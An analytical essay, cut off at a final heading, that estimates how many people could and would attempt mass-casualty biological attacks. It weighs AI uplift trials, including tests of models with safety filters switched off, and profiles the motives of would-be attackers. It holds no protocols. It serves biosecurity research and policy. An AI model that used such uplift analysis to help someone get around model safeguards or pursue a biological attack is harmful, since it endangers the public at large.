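# People Both Able and Willing to Attempt Mass-Casualty Biological Attacks, and Whether AI Increases Their Number

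## The claim and the terms needed to judge it

Bioterrorism is the deliberate release of a harmful virus, bacterium or toxin by people who are not acting for a state. It is rare. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, Steph Batalis of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology put the number of biological attacks of any kind in history at fewer than a couple of dozen. The deadliest by an individual or small group, the 2001 anthrax letters in the United States, killed five people.

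Concern has grown since about 2023 because large language models (the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) have become good at answering biology questions and coaching people through unfamiliar technical work. The worry is that an AI system might make up for missing training in people who already want to kill on a large scale but don't have the skills to do it with a pathogen.

Anyone who expects such an attack to kill tens of thousands or millions of people is predicting a much higher death toll than past attacks have caused. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) calls the habit of inferring future risks only from past experience the "Lucretius problem". Because of this problem, the small historical death toll does not disprove the prediction. But the record does not support the prediction either, so each part of it needs its own evidence.

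### The argument in four premises

Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows:

1. Some people want to cause mass death.
2. Almost none of them can achieve it with biology.
3. AI gives them the skill they lack.
4. Enough of them would then try.

Part of the claim predates chatbots. In *Agential Risks*, Émile Torres (2016), writing as Phil Torres, complained that scholars of human extinction had studied dangerous technologies closely but had hardly looked at the people who might use them. Because a tool does nothing without somebody to use it, Torres proposed studying the "agent-tool coupling". Torres imagined a peaceable world with many technologies that could wipe out a species, and a world of warmongers with only one. The second world is more dangerous, but anyone who looked only at the technologies would pick the first. Torres also thought that people with private grudges had so far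 done little damage because their means were limited, and expected those limits to fall away as technology became more powerful and easier to get.

Holden Karnofsky writes in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024) that very few people know how to make any particular chemical or biological weapon, and even fewer also want to make one. An expert might be able to coach a novice remotely through messages, pictures and video. If an AI model could do the same, everyone with access to it would have an expert adviser. Karnofsky adds two conditions that later retellings often omit. The danger arises if users can get the model to help them despite its safeguards, and it depends on how well society controls the materials, which expert advice alone does not supply.

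Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, makes a stronger claim in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He argues that ability and motive "may even be negatively correlated", because a person capable of releasing a plague probably has a doctorate, a promising career, a disciplined temperament and a great deal to lose, and such people seldom want to kill large numbers of strangers. In his view, AI would break that link by giving an undisciplined, unskilled person who wants to kill the abilities of a trained virologist. Amodei grants that skilled killers exist, citing Theodore Kaczynski, the mathematician who sent bombs by post and evaded capture for nearly twenty years, but he regards them as rare exceptions.

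More powerful means of attack may also change which people pose a threat. Terrorists have mostly used violence for political ends. Someone who sincerely believes the planet would be better off without humans has no reason to carry out an attack that kills fifty people, and may well think it cruel and pointless. Such a person does not appear in the history of terrorism and would become a concern only once a small group could plausibly kill nearly everyone. If this is right, a count of past terrorists leaves out some of the people who should worry us most. This is very hard to check because, by assumption, these people have done nothing yet.

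All four versions of the claim are about existing skills spreading to more people. AI might also help experts or state laboratories make something worse than anyone can make today, which Karnofsky treats as a separate risk with separate tests. Most of the biosecurity experts whom Transformer interviewed were more worried about sophisticated actors than about novices, so a low estimate for novices would leave much of the field's concern unaddressed.

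### Definitions

Much disagreement about this subject comes from terms used loosely. "Capable" can describe someone who has passed a laboratory course or someone who has got away with a crime, and "wanting" can describe anything from posting a remark on a message board to working for years toward an attack. Several of the definitions below follow *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a report from the research organization GovAI.

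- *Able*: having the skill, the money and the operational competence to produce and release a harmful biological agent. A person who could do the laboratory work in a well-run teaching laboratory, but who would fail or get caught outside it, is not able.
- *Willing*: ready to put at least a month of sustained effort into such an attack. Approving of mass death, or fantasizing about it, is not enough. The bar is still fairly low, since a person who gives up in the sixth week clears it.
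- *Pool*: the people who are able and willing at the same time.
- *Lone actor*: one person, or a group of up to five, whom no organization or state directs. Sharing an organization's ideology does not disqualify anyone. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, falls outside the term because more than five of its members worked on weapons.
- *Epidemic attack*: a deliberate release of a contagious agent that kills more than 10,000 people. Righetti counts deaths over three years.
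- *Uplift*: the gain in a person's chance of success that comes from using AI rather than other available tools, such as search engines, textbooks and instructional videos.

People report uplift either as a ratio or as a difference in percentage points. A rise from 1% to 3% and a rise from 30% to 90% both triple the chance of success, but among a hundred people the first adds two successes and the second adds sixty. Amodei writes that Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 suggested AI was "perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success" in several relevant areas. How many people this would make newly able depends on their chance of success without AI. It also matters whether the tested model had its safeguards switched on, because most of the argument concerns what a model could do for someone who had got around them.

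### Why contagious agents dominate the argument

With most weapons, killing more people takes more explosive, more poison or more accomplices. A contagious agent spreads from person to person with no further effort by the attacker. The death toll then depends on the agent and on how fast the public and health services respond, and hardly at all on the attacker's resources. The claim that one person could kill a million people depends on this difference. Amodei adds that defence has no such advantage, because detection, vaccination and treatment must all be organized quickly across very large numbers of people.

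Righetti restricts the analysis to epidemics because they could kill more than 100,000 people, which few other kinds of attack could do. It covers only lone actors because they are among the least likely to succeed today, which gives AI the most room to improve their chances. The resulting estimate excludes attacks with non-contagious agents and attacks by states, so Righetti suggests reading it as a lower bound on the total biological risk from AI.

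Contagion removes the limit on harm, but it also deters most potential attackers. Second Thoughts' *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* gives practical reasons: nobody can control when a virus spreads or whom it infects, and a group that vaccinated its own side first would struggle to hide it. An estimate that combines the number of ordinary terrorists with the death toll of a pandemic therefore includes many attackers whom contagion would deter.

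### Why skill and wish must be multiplied

The size of the pool follows from a short formula. For each group of people, multiply the number of people in the group by the share who are able and by the share who are willing, then add up the groups:

Pool = Σ N(g) × a(g) × w(g)

Here N(g) is the number of people in group g, a(g) is the share of them who are able, and w(g) is the share of those able people who are also willing. If w(g) is instead the share who become willing in a given year, the result is also a yearly figure. Righetti's numerical model has this form at its core. It sorts people by education because a small group with doctorates in laboratory biology and a very large group with general science degrees differ so much in skill that an average over both would describe neither. To estimate the number of epidemics, one must also multiply this pool by the chance that a release takes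 hold and spreads.

In an invented country of 10 million adults, one in 10,000 is able (1,000 people) and one in 100,000 is willing (100 people). If skill and wish are unrelated, the expected number of people with both is 1,000 divided by 100,000, or 0.01. That is an average of one person across a hundred countries of this size, even though either number alone sounds alarming. Now suppose that AI raises the able to one adult in 100.

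| Assumption | People able | Expected pool |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI; skill and wish unrelated | 1,000 | 0.01 |
| Before AI; wish ten times rarer among the able | 1,000 | 0.001 |
| With AI; skill and wish unrelated | 100,000 | 1 |
| With AI; wish ten times rarer, but only among the 1,000 who were able before | 100,000 | 0.99 |
| With AI; willing people ten times less likely than others to become able | 100,000 | 0.1 |

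If ability and the wish to kill are unrelated, AI multiplies the pool by 100. If trained people are unusually peaceable, as Amodei supposes, the starting pool is smaller and the increase is nearly a thousandfold, because the newly able are ordinary people, who want to kill at the ordinary rate. The last row shows a correlation that makes the increase smaller. Using an AI coach still takes months of patience and some competence, and if people who want mass death tend to lack both, they will gain less from AI than other people will. This correlation and the one Amodei supposes can both hold at once.

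The example also shows that a small overlap is weak evidence for Amodei's version, because two rare traits will seldom occur in the same person even if they are unrelated. To show that skill and the wish to attack are negatively correlated, we would need evidence that trained biologists turn to mass violence less often than other people, which is hard to establish because such violence is so rare.

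There is similar dependence within the separate terms. Righetti's reviewers pointed out that people who manage the difficult laboratory work are probably more capable or more determined than average, so they should be more likely than the general population to overcome the remaining obstacles. AI could also raise w(g) directly by making a biological attack come to mind more readily or seem more feasible. An estimate that holds willingness fixed while ability rises may then be too low.

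### What would count against each premise

The claim that some people want mass death is hard to refute outright, since a few cases are enough to make it true. A low rate of such people could still weaken the argument. If detailed studies of attackers and plotters found that nearly all of them had limited aims, such as harming a particular enemy, winning a political concession or attacking a single school, then w(g) could be so small that even a large a(g) would leave the pool near zero. Torres offers some evidence for a low rate with a thought experiment in which everyone on Earth has access to a "doomsday button". Fewer kinds of people would press it than one might suspect, because they would have to be both suicidal and omnicidal, meaning that they want all or nearly all human beings dead. Political terrorists and states want to change the world and live in it afterwards, and Torres found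 no notable group that was both suicidal and omnicidal. This test is stricter than the argument needs, since a person can want 10,000 deaths without wanting everyone's.

The second premise, that almost none of these people can do it, would be false if a great many people were already able. American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in the biological and biomedical sciences every year, as Transformer notes, and attacks remain extremely rare. If a large share of those graduates could carry one out, attacks would be rare because few people want to commit them, and AI would be adding skill that was not in short supply. Batalis thinks there are too few cases to tell whether a lack of knowledge or something else has been holding people back. Because the historical record fits both explanations, testing the premise requires counting capable people directly. The number of doctorates is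 a poor substitute for that count, since training in much of biology includes little of the relevant laboratory work.

The premise that AI supplies the missing skill is the easiest of the four to test. Karnofsky's earlier primer, *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024), describes the ideal experiment. Determined and reasonably talented people without deep expertise would attempt the whole task with basic equipment, public sources and an AI model, and a control group would attempt it without the model. Karnofsky imagines someone with a college education and perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend, and suggests a chance of success above 10% as one possible threshold for concern. Nobody can safely run that experiment, but researchers can set harmless tasks of similar difficulty. If the group with AI did no better than the control group, that would be evidence against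 the premise for the models tested only, provided the trial was large enough to detect a difference and participants got the best out of the model. The premise could also fail if controls on materials stopped people who had all the knowledge they needed.

Amodei raises what he calls "the best objection" to the last premise, that enough people would then try. Violent individuals may not want a weapon that could infect them and does not suit their military fantasies, and few of them may have the patience for months of work. Evidence for this objection would include attackers who had the means for a biological attack and chose guns or explosives anyway, or who began a biological project and soon dropped it. Amodei replies that motives change, that ideological terrorists such as the September 11 hijackers prepared for a long time, and that the motive "only has to materialize once". This last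 point is fair about the stakes, but it doesn't give the rate that the formula needs. A motive that materializes once in five years calls for very different precautions from one that materializes once in five thousand. Amodei says he would bet against attacks happening as soon as they become widely possible. He is concerned about the risk added up over millions of people and several years.

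## Counting the people who are able, and what AI adds

Nobody can directly observe what share of each group is able, because almost nobody tries. Righetti therefore estimates the number of able people in steps. The estimate starts with people who have a certain level of education and enough money, then narrows to those who could do the laboratory work under good conditions, and then to those who would also get past the obstacles outside the laboratory. The head counts start from official statistics, but the success rates are judgements and have much wider ranges.

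### Education and money

Righetti counts the working-age people worldwide who could find the $10,000 to $100,000 that the equipment might cost, and groups them by education. About 150,000 have a doctorate in laboratory ("wet-lab") biology. About 20 million have a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (called "graduates" below). About 200 million more have neither qualification.

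These figures start from the United States, where the data are good. American universities award about 2,600 relevant doctorates a year, far fewer than the total for all biological and biomedical fields. Righetti multiplies this by 16, rather than by the 45 or so years of a working life, because such doctorates were less common in the past and older training may be less relevant. That gives about 42,000 people of working age. If 60% of them have the money, 25,000 remain, and multiplying by 3.5 to include the rest of the world gives 87,000. Righetti rounds this to 100,000, then raises it to 150,000 after comparing it with private estimates.

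The multiplier of 3.5 is a compromise between several measures of America's share of the world, including its share of high-income people, research spending and universities. It could easily be wrong by a factor of two, but the uncertainty about skill is much larger. Education is also only a rough guide to ability. An experienced laboratory technician without a doctorate counts as an ordinary graduate, or falls into neither group. Righetti notes that one could sort people by wealth or drive instead.

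### Success in the laboratory

The laboratory success rate is the share of a group who could produce a known virus if they had the equipment and nobody interfered. Righetti estimates it at 20% for people with the doctorate (90% range of 5% to 50%), 1% for graduates (0.1% to 4%) and 0.05% for everyone else (0.005% to 0.2%). The summary of Righetti's report rounds the last figure up to 0.1%.

The experts Righetti interviewed disagreed sharply. Some thought that even a trained biologist would struggle with a virus outside their own specialty, while others thought most novices could succeed with online resources and courses. Righetti found only one earlier explicit estimate, by Rose and colleagues (2024), whose twelve experts gave novices a 0–5% chance of success and highly skilled people 55–75%. As a rough check, Righetti used error rates from other technical work, such as surgery, which suggested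 about 13% for people with the doctorate and 0.02% for graduates.

The most detailed evidence comes from Williams and colleagues (2025), who surveyed 46 subject-matter experts and 22 superforecasters on how the chance of success grows with effort. The median respondent gave a graduate a 0.8% chance after three months of work, 3.5% after six months and 7% after a year. Combining such estimates with answers about how long people would keep trying gives an overall chance of success of about 1% for graduates and 11% for people with a doctorate. Even without the most extreme responses, the answers spanned several orders of magnitude, so the median shouldn't be read as a consensus.

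### How long people keep trying

Someone who gives up after six weeks is much less likely to succeed than someone who works for a year, so Righetti estimates persistence separately and uses it to calculate the laboratory success rate. The shares below are of people who have already spent a month trying.

| Effort | Share still trying (Righetti) | Share still trying (survey median) | Graduate's chance of success after this much effort (survey median) |
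|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 32% | 35% | 0.8% |
| 6 months | 16% | 15% | 3.5% |
| 12 months | 8% | 5% | 7% |

The evidence on persistence is indirect. In case studies of bomb plots and biological crimes, between 5% and 45% of plots took a year or more to prepare, depending on the set of cases. Righetti also looked at diets, New Year's resolutions and gym memberships, for which data are plentiful but of little relevance to terrorists.

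In a worked example, most successes come from the few graduates who persist. Of 1,000 graduates who each give at least a month, about 680 stop before the third month, 160 stop between three and six months, 80 stop between six months and a year, and 80 continue for a year or longer. If everyone who stops before three months fails, and the others succeed at the rate for the last milestone they passed, the expected successes are 1.3 among those who stop between three and six months, 2.8 among those who stop between six months and a year, and 5.6 among those who continue longer. The total is just under 10 in 1,000, which matches Righetti's 1%. Using the survey's own figures for persistence, Righetti calculates that people who would work for at least six months account for 85% of graduates' successes.

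An AI model that helped only the most patient users could therefore raise the total by only a limited amount. Even if all 80 of the people who stay for a year succeeded, the overall rate would be about 8%. A model that gave the 680 who quit first a 10% chance of success would have almost the same effect, because it would add 68 successes. Righetti concludes that AI would have a large effect only if it sped novices up enough for them to succeed within three to six months, which is a demanding standard. AI might also keep some people from quitting, and an estimate that treats persistence as fixed leaves that out.

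### Obstacles outside the laboratory

The operational success rate is the share of people with the laboratory skill who would also manage to obtain materials, set up a working laboratory, avoid detection and carry out a release. To estimate it, Righetti compares several kinds of difficult or illegal undertaking. In one database of attempts to acquire unconventional weapons, 10 of the 48 individuals who sought a biological agent got one. Of 32 known plots against American presidents since the Second World War, 2 injured their target, which Righetti takes as a lower bound because presidents are so well guarded. Thieves succeeded in 18 of 23 elaborate heists, which Righetti takes as an upper bound because the thieves had better resources and the studies probably over-represented successes.

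These comparisons suggest a rate of about 20% for people in general. Righetti adjusts it upward for people who have already succeeded in the laboratory, but the report is inconsistent about the size of the adjustment. The text gives 50% for people without the doctorate, while the table of estimates gives 26% for them and 65% for people with the doctorate. The report's summary labels a similar set of figures as the share "caught or stopped", but the body and the arithmetic treat them as rates of success. The count below uses the lower figures.

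| Group | People with the money | Could do the laboratory work | Would also succeed operationally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctorate in laboratory biology | 150,000 | 30,000 (20%) | 19,500 (65%) |
| Graduates | 20 million | 200,000 (1%) | 52,000 (26%) |
| Others | 200 million | 100,000 (0.05%) | 26,000 (26%) |
| Total | about 220 million | 330,000 | 97,500 |

Using 50% for graduates and others would raise the total to about 170,000. Righetti's own simulations give 89,000, with a 90% range from 23,000 to 405,000.

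Among people with the money to attempt a mass-casualty biological attack, about one in 2,000 is already able to do so. That share is tiny, but it amounts to the population of a small city. Most of these people do not have a relevant doctorate. They are the unusually capable and persistent few in a much larger group of less trained people, and a small percentage gain from AI would add the most people in that group.

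To estimate how much AI might add, Righetti imagines a trial in which AI enables an extra ten in every hundred graduates to produce the benchmark virus within three months. In the scenario based on this result, laboratory success rises to 40% for people with the doctorate, 11% for graduates and 1% for others. The number of able people grows elevenfold, to about 981,000. This growth comes from the higher laboratory rates, because the scenario leaves the operational rates unchanged.

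### What novices achieved with AI

The largest hands-on trial so far took place in Massachusetts in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026; Righetti is a senior author) tested 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. It randomly assigned 77 to use leading AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and had their safety filters switched off. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five laboratory tasks that together stood in for producing a virus. Nobody taught them how to do the tasks, and the staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

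The main test was whether participants completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. A standard 95% confidence interval calculated from these counts ranges from about ten percentage points worse with AI to about seven points better. The ten-point gain in Righetti's scenario falls just outside that range, though the scenario involved different people, tasks and time limits.

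Other results favoured the AI group. People with AI succeeded more often on four of the five individual tasks and were ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. The largest gap on a task was 69% with AI against 55% without, just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. Hong and colleagues also pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.6. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main test, but it is probably the best single estimate of AI's effect on these novices. The lack of a significant difference in the main test does not show that AI had no effect, because success was so rare that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

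The records of how people used the models suggest why the gain was small. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. On the one task with enough successes to check, people who used AI more did no better than people who used it less. On one of the harder tasks, the models often gave wrong technical details that participants could not check. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with AI came to see it as less helpful, while people without it grew more convinced that it would have helped them. AI also did not keep people from dropping out, as 64 people in each group met the attendance requirement.

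The trial's 156 hours amount to about four weeks of full-time work, so it measured AI's effect on people who persist for roughly a month. But the trial was easier than a real attempt, because participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory with the materials already there, did the tasks separately, and had nothing to hide. The 6.6% success rate without AI is therefore not an estimate of how many novices could produce a virus on their own.

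Experts and superforecasters predicted that 27% of people with AI and 12% of people without it would finish the central tasks. They overestimated both rates and expected a large benefit from AI that did not appear. Their errors are a reason for caution about the Williams survey, which asked similar people similar questions.

An earlier, much smaller study looks more favourable to AI. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) gave a harmless three-day task to ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had no laboratory experience. On the first attempt, three of the five people with AI finished, compared with one of the five without it. If AI made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would still occur by chance about a quarter of the time. After a second attempt, four of the five with AI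 had finished, as had two or three of the five without it (the paper's total does not match its description of the attempts). Experts also helped participants who got stuck, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. Romero-Severson and colleagues present the study as a pilot and draw no firm conclusion about the size of the effect.

AI makes a much larger difference when the work stays on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices answered biology questions and did coding exercises with or without AI. Accuracy was about 5% without AI and over 17% with it. The paper reports this as "4.16×", but that is a ratio of odds, and accuracy itself was about three and a half times as high. The exception was a set of long-form virology tasks, on which the two groups scored about the same. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) review this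 literature in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* and conclude that AI has so far helped mainly with digital work. The evidence is mixed even there, and they cite earlier studies by OpenAI and the research organization RAND in which AI did not significantly improve people's plans for biological attacks.

### What developers concluded in 2026

AI companies have to decide how to release each new model without waiting for a long laboratory trial. They set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and publish their conclusions in system cards, which describe a model's abilities and safety tests.

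Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model meets CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It meets CB-2 if it could substitute for the rare experts whose skills are the limiting factor in developing a new one. In June 2026 Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 as a CB-1 model and judged that it fell short of CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". Anthropic thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but was less sure about novices. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Anthropic found it "difficult to say" whether people with undergraduate-level technical knowledge could use the model to develop such weapons.

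Anthropic used firmer wording in its September system card for Mythos 5.1, judging that the model did have CB-1 capabilities and again placing it below CB-2 with some uncertainty. It reached the same verdict on CB-2 for Mythos 5.2 in November. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with that verdict but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

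A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology, which is close to CB-1, if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI applied the High rating to ChatGPT agent in 2025 as a precaution, but said it had no definitive evidence that the model could do this. OpenAI has since given the rating to cheaper and faster products. The technology site Tokenfeed reports that GPT-5.5 Instant was the first model in the fast "Instant" series to receive it.

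These ratings are decisions about safeguards, which a company can sensibly adopt before it has proof. They do not provide a success rate for the formula. The tests behind them also tend to measure advice and planning. For Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model from April 2026, more than a dozen experts probed what the model could contribute and gave it a median rating of 2 out of 4, according to an online summary of the system card's *Section 2*. In a separate trial, virology protocols still had an average of 4.3 critical failures. These results suggest that AI saves experts time but still makes serious mistakes, and they do not show what a novice could do in a laboratory.

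The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) that models had overtaken PhD-level experts at troubleshooting laboratory work. It also found that models with tools such as web search could increasingly automate parts of sensitive biology work.

The number of people a model helps also depends on who can use its full abilities. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has biology safeguards, while organizations must apply for access to Mythos.

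### Old trials and high test scores

Hong and colleagues tested models that were current in mid-2025, and AI companies have released several generations since. Better models should fix some of the problems in that trial, especially the wrong technical details that novices could not spot. People have also had more practice with AI. According to a later analysis cited by Chan and colleagues, such trials understate the risk, the need for hands-on skill is exaggerated, and current models can guide a user accurately through a complete procedure for producing a virus. It would therefore be a mistake to use the 1.4-fold estimate as a measure of what AI can do in late 2026, since it is more likely to be too low than too high.

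High test scores are a poor substitute, however. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, points out that by early 2025 OpenAI's o3 had already outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Participants in the trial could use o3, and most still failed. Since o3 made so little difference in the lab despite its high score, a higher score on the same kind of test cannot establish that the difference is now large. Accurate guidance also helps only if the user can follow it, notice when something has gone wrong and describe the problem well enough to get a useful answer.

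The trial's age is a reason to doubt its number, but a number taken from a test would not be a good replacement, given the gap between scores and results. A comparable trial with current models is missing. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, written by someone who helped run the 2025 trial, recommends repeating such studies every six months if possible. It also says that nobody yet knows whether such studies overestimate or underestimate the effect of AI in the real world.

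Until then, the range of plausible answers is very wide. Hong and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate a gain from AI of about 1.3-fold for the three central tasks together. If the same gain applied to Righetti's 20 million graduates, their laboratory success rate would rise from 1% to about 1.3%, and roughly 60,000 more of them could do the laboratory work. The ten-point gain in Righetti's scenario would add 2 million. The evidence from 2025 is much closer to the low figure. Developers' judgements in 2026 suggest that the true number has since risen, but don't show by how much.

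A large gain in skill might also produce a smaller increase in risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters considered a future repeat of the trial in which AI made novices five times as likely to succeed. They associated that result with only a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. This may be partly because such outbreaks can also come from accidents and from people who are already skilled. It also fits the view that most people who gained the skill would never want to use it for an attack.

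## Sorting motives: who would want mass death

People who gain laboratory skill from AI increase the number of potential attackers only if some of them also want mass death. People who say they want it give very different reasons, and a contagious weapon serves some of their goals but undermines others. It suits someone who thinks human life should end, but not someone who wants a government to change its policy, because that goal requires people left alive to govern.

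### Five motives

Torres sorts those who would want mass death in three works. *Agential Risks* lists religious terrorists, ecoterrorists and "idiosyncratic actors" with private reasons, alongside states and superintelligent machines. *Who would destroy the world?* (2016) adds people who would end life to end suffering, and a longer 2018 paper treats misanthropes as a separate group. Without states and machines, the three works cover five motives.

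- *Apocalyptic belief.* The present world must be destroyed so that a better one can follow. Torres considers such believers more dangerous than political terrorists because they care about the next world more than this one. Many of them, however, expect God or fate to do the destroying and merely prepare for it.
- *Misanthropy.* Human beings are hateful as such. Righetti quotes one misanthrope from Torres's 2018 paper: "I email the president weekly and beg him to push the button."
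- *Radical environmentalism.* Nature would be better off with far fewer people, or none. Almost all environmentalists reject violence, including the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, which wants people to stop having children. James Lee did not. In 2010 Lee took hostages at the Discovery Channel's building near Washington and demanded programmes against human reproduction, and police shot him dead.
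- *Ending suffering.* Negative utilitarianism is the moral view that reducing suffering matters more than increasing happiness. The philosopher R. N. Smart pointed out in 1958 that a strict version seems to recommend killing everyone painlessly, since nobody would be left to suffer. Smart meant this as an objection to the view.
- *Personal grievance.* Somebody feels wronged and wants revenge. Marvin Heemeyer, a Colorado welder who had lost a zoning dispute, spent more than two hours in 2004 demolishing buildings with an armoured bulldozer and then shot himself. Nobody else died. Torres thinks that this type probably has the most potential members.

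The categories overlap. Heemeyer had a grudge against a town, but also believed God had assigned him the task. Righetti suggests that some lone attackers may decide on violence first and then find an ideology to justify it. One possible example is Thomas Crooks, who shot at Donald Trump in 2024 without any clear political motive and may have been looking for a place to commit mass violence. Other motives fit none of the five categories. For example, the scientist suspected of sending the 2001 anthrax letters may have wanted to win support for a vaccine programme.

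### Four aims

A motive explains why someone wants to do harm. It doesn't settle how much harm would satisfy them. Torres (2023), in *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, therefore adds a second classification, by aim:

1. killing a large part of the human population;
2. destroying civilization;
3. provoking global violence or an apocalyptic war;
4. causing human extinction.

One person can have several of these aims, though many treat only one as the ultimate goal. Torres describes aims as "largely orthogonal" to motives, meaning that you can infer little about one from the other. For example, people motivated by radical environmentalism have called for three different outcomes.

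| Person or group | Motive | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| Ted Kaczynski | Radical environmentalism | End industrial civilization |
| Pentti Linkola, Finnish activist | Radical environmentalism | Kill a large part of humanity |
| Gaia Liberation Front | Radical environmentalism | Extinction |
| A strict negative utilitarian (hypothetical) | Ending suffering | Extinction |
| Aum Shinrikyo | Apocalyptic belief | Provoke a general war |

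An analyst who recorded only the motive would group the first three together and might count all of them as wanting everyone dead. Recording only the aim would group the Gaia Liberation Front with the negative utilitarian, though the two might react differently to new evidence or arguments, because the Front wants to save the biosphere and the negative utilitarian might be as troubled by the suffering of wild animals as by that of humans.

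A person's aim also affects which plans they would accept. Torres argues that a negative utilitarian would want a method likely to kill everyone, because a partial catastrophe would leave many survivors in misery. Kaczynski wanted people to live without industry, so he needed survivors. The American group R.I.S.E. planned to repopulate the Earth with its own members, so it needed the planet to remain habitable.

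An epidemic attack, as defined here, requires 10,000 deaths, which is far below any of the four aims. Someone who tried and failed to cause extinction could easily kill that many, and someone who wanted only to bring down industry might too, if they found the deaths acceptable. Torres's requirement that a person be both suicidal and omnicidal applies only to extinction. A person who wants civilization to collapse need be neither. When counting the willing, we should therefore include anyone who would knowingly cause mass death in pursuit of their goal, even if mass death is not the goal itself.

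### Kaczynski, Harris and the Palm Springs bomber

Kaczynski wanted to end industrial society through a revolution against "the economic and technological basis of the present society", which he wrote might or might not involve violence. Between 1978 and 1995, he sent bombs to selected people, killing three. According to Torres, Kaczynski did not intend these bombings to achieve his larger goal, but he would probably have pressed a button that ended civilization if he had had one. Righetti reports that some people cite Kaczynski as an attacker who might have used viruses if he had had access to modern biology.

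Both suggestions are guesses about what he would have done with other means. His history shows, as Amodei grants, that a skilled person can also want to kill. It is weaker evidence that he wanted mass death, since he chose his victims individually.

In 1999, Eric Harris and Dylan Klebold killed 12 students and a teacher at Columbine High School in Colorado. Their largest bombs failed to explode, but could have killed as many as 488 people in the cafeteria. Harris wrote privately that he hated humanity and wanted to kill mankind. According to Torres, the two teenagers hoped to match the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, and their deeper motive was probably revenge on school bullies.

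There is strong evidence that Harris wanted hundreds of people to die at random, because he helped build and place bombs that could have killed that many. The evidence that he wanted everyone to die is weaker, because it rests on what he wrote. Torres thinks Harris and Klebold would have pressed a doomsday button, which seems plausible for Harris. But pressing a button is much easier than spending months on laboratory work, and the attack doesn't show whether either of them would have done such work.

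The most recent of the three cases is the only one to involve AI. On 17 May 2025, Guy Edward Bartkus, aged 25, detonated a car bomb outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring several other people. The US Department of Justice's *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges* (2025) attributes the attack to pro-mortalism and anti-natalism, which it summarizes as the belief that nobody should be born without consenting and that not existing is best. GNET (2025), a research network on extremism and technology, calls his outlook efilism (from "life" spelled backwards), which extends the argument against birth to all beings that can suffer. GNET adds that nobody had previously linked efilism to violent extremism.

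Bartkus left writings and recordings. Blaze Media's *Fertility clinic bombing suspect declared war on 'pro-lifers' in alleged manifesto* quotes him as saying, "I think we need a war against pro-lifers." By "pro-lifers" he seems to have meant anyone in favour of creating life, not only opponents of abortion. His attack, on a single clinic, was much narrower than his beliefs. *Seattle man charged with supplying explosive chemicals to bomber of Palm Springs fertility clinic* (Ding, Tucker and Offenhartz, 2025) reports that the clinic was closed at the time and that the embryos stored there survived.

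He apparently had help. Prosecutors charged Daniel Park, whom Bartkus had met in fringe online forums, with supplying materials. They also allege that Park spent two weeks at Bartkus's home, where the two ran experiments in a garage. These claims come from a criminal complaint and are not court findings. Even if they are true, Bartkus still counts as a lone actor, because the category includes groups of up to five.

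The same complaint describes records from an AI chat application showing that Bartkus researched how to make powerful explosions three days before Park arrived, nearly four months before the bombing. The records are evidence that he used AI while preparing, but not of uplift, because the department does not describe the answers or how they compared with an ordinary web search. His interest in explosives did not come from AI, and it seems his early skill didn't either. ABC News' *Palm Springs bombing suspect appears to have posted bomb tests on YouTube* describes an archived channel, apparently his, with videos going back at least six years.

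All three men pursued violence for too long to have been acting on impulse, and all three did far less than the most they had talked about. One explanation, which Torres favours for attackers of this type, is that they lacked the means. Another is that people with vast hatreds or theories usually want to hurt someone in particular. The failed bombs at Columbine fit the first explanation, and Kaczynski's choice of victims fits the second. None of the three was willing in the strict sense, since there is no sign that any of them worked on a biological attack.

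### The problem of killing one's own side

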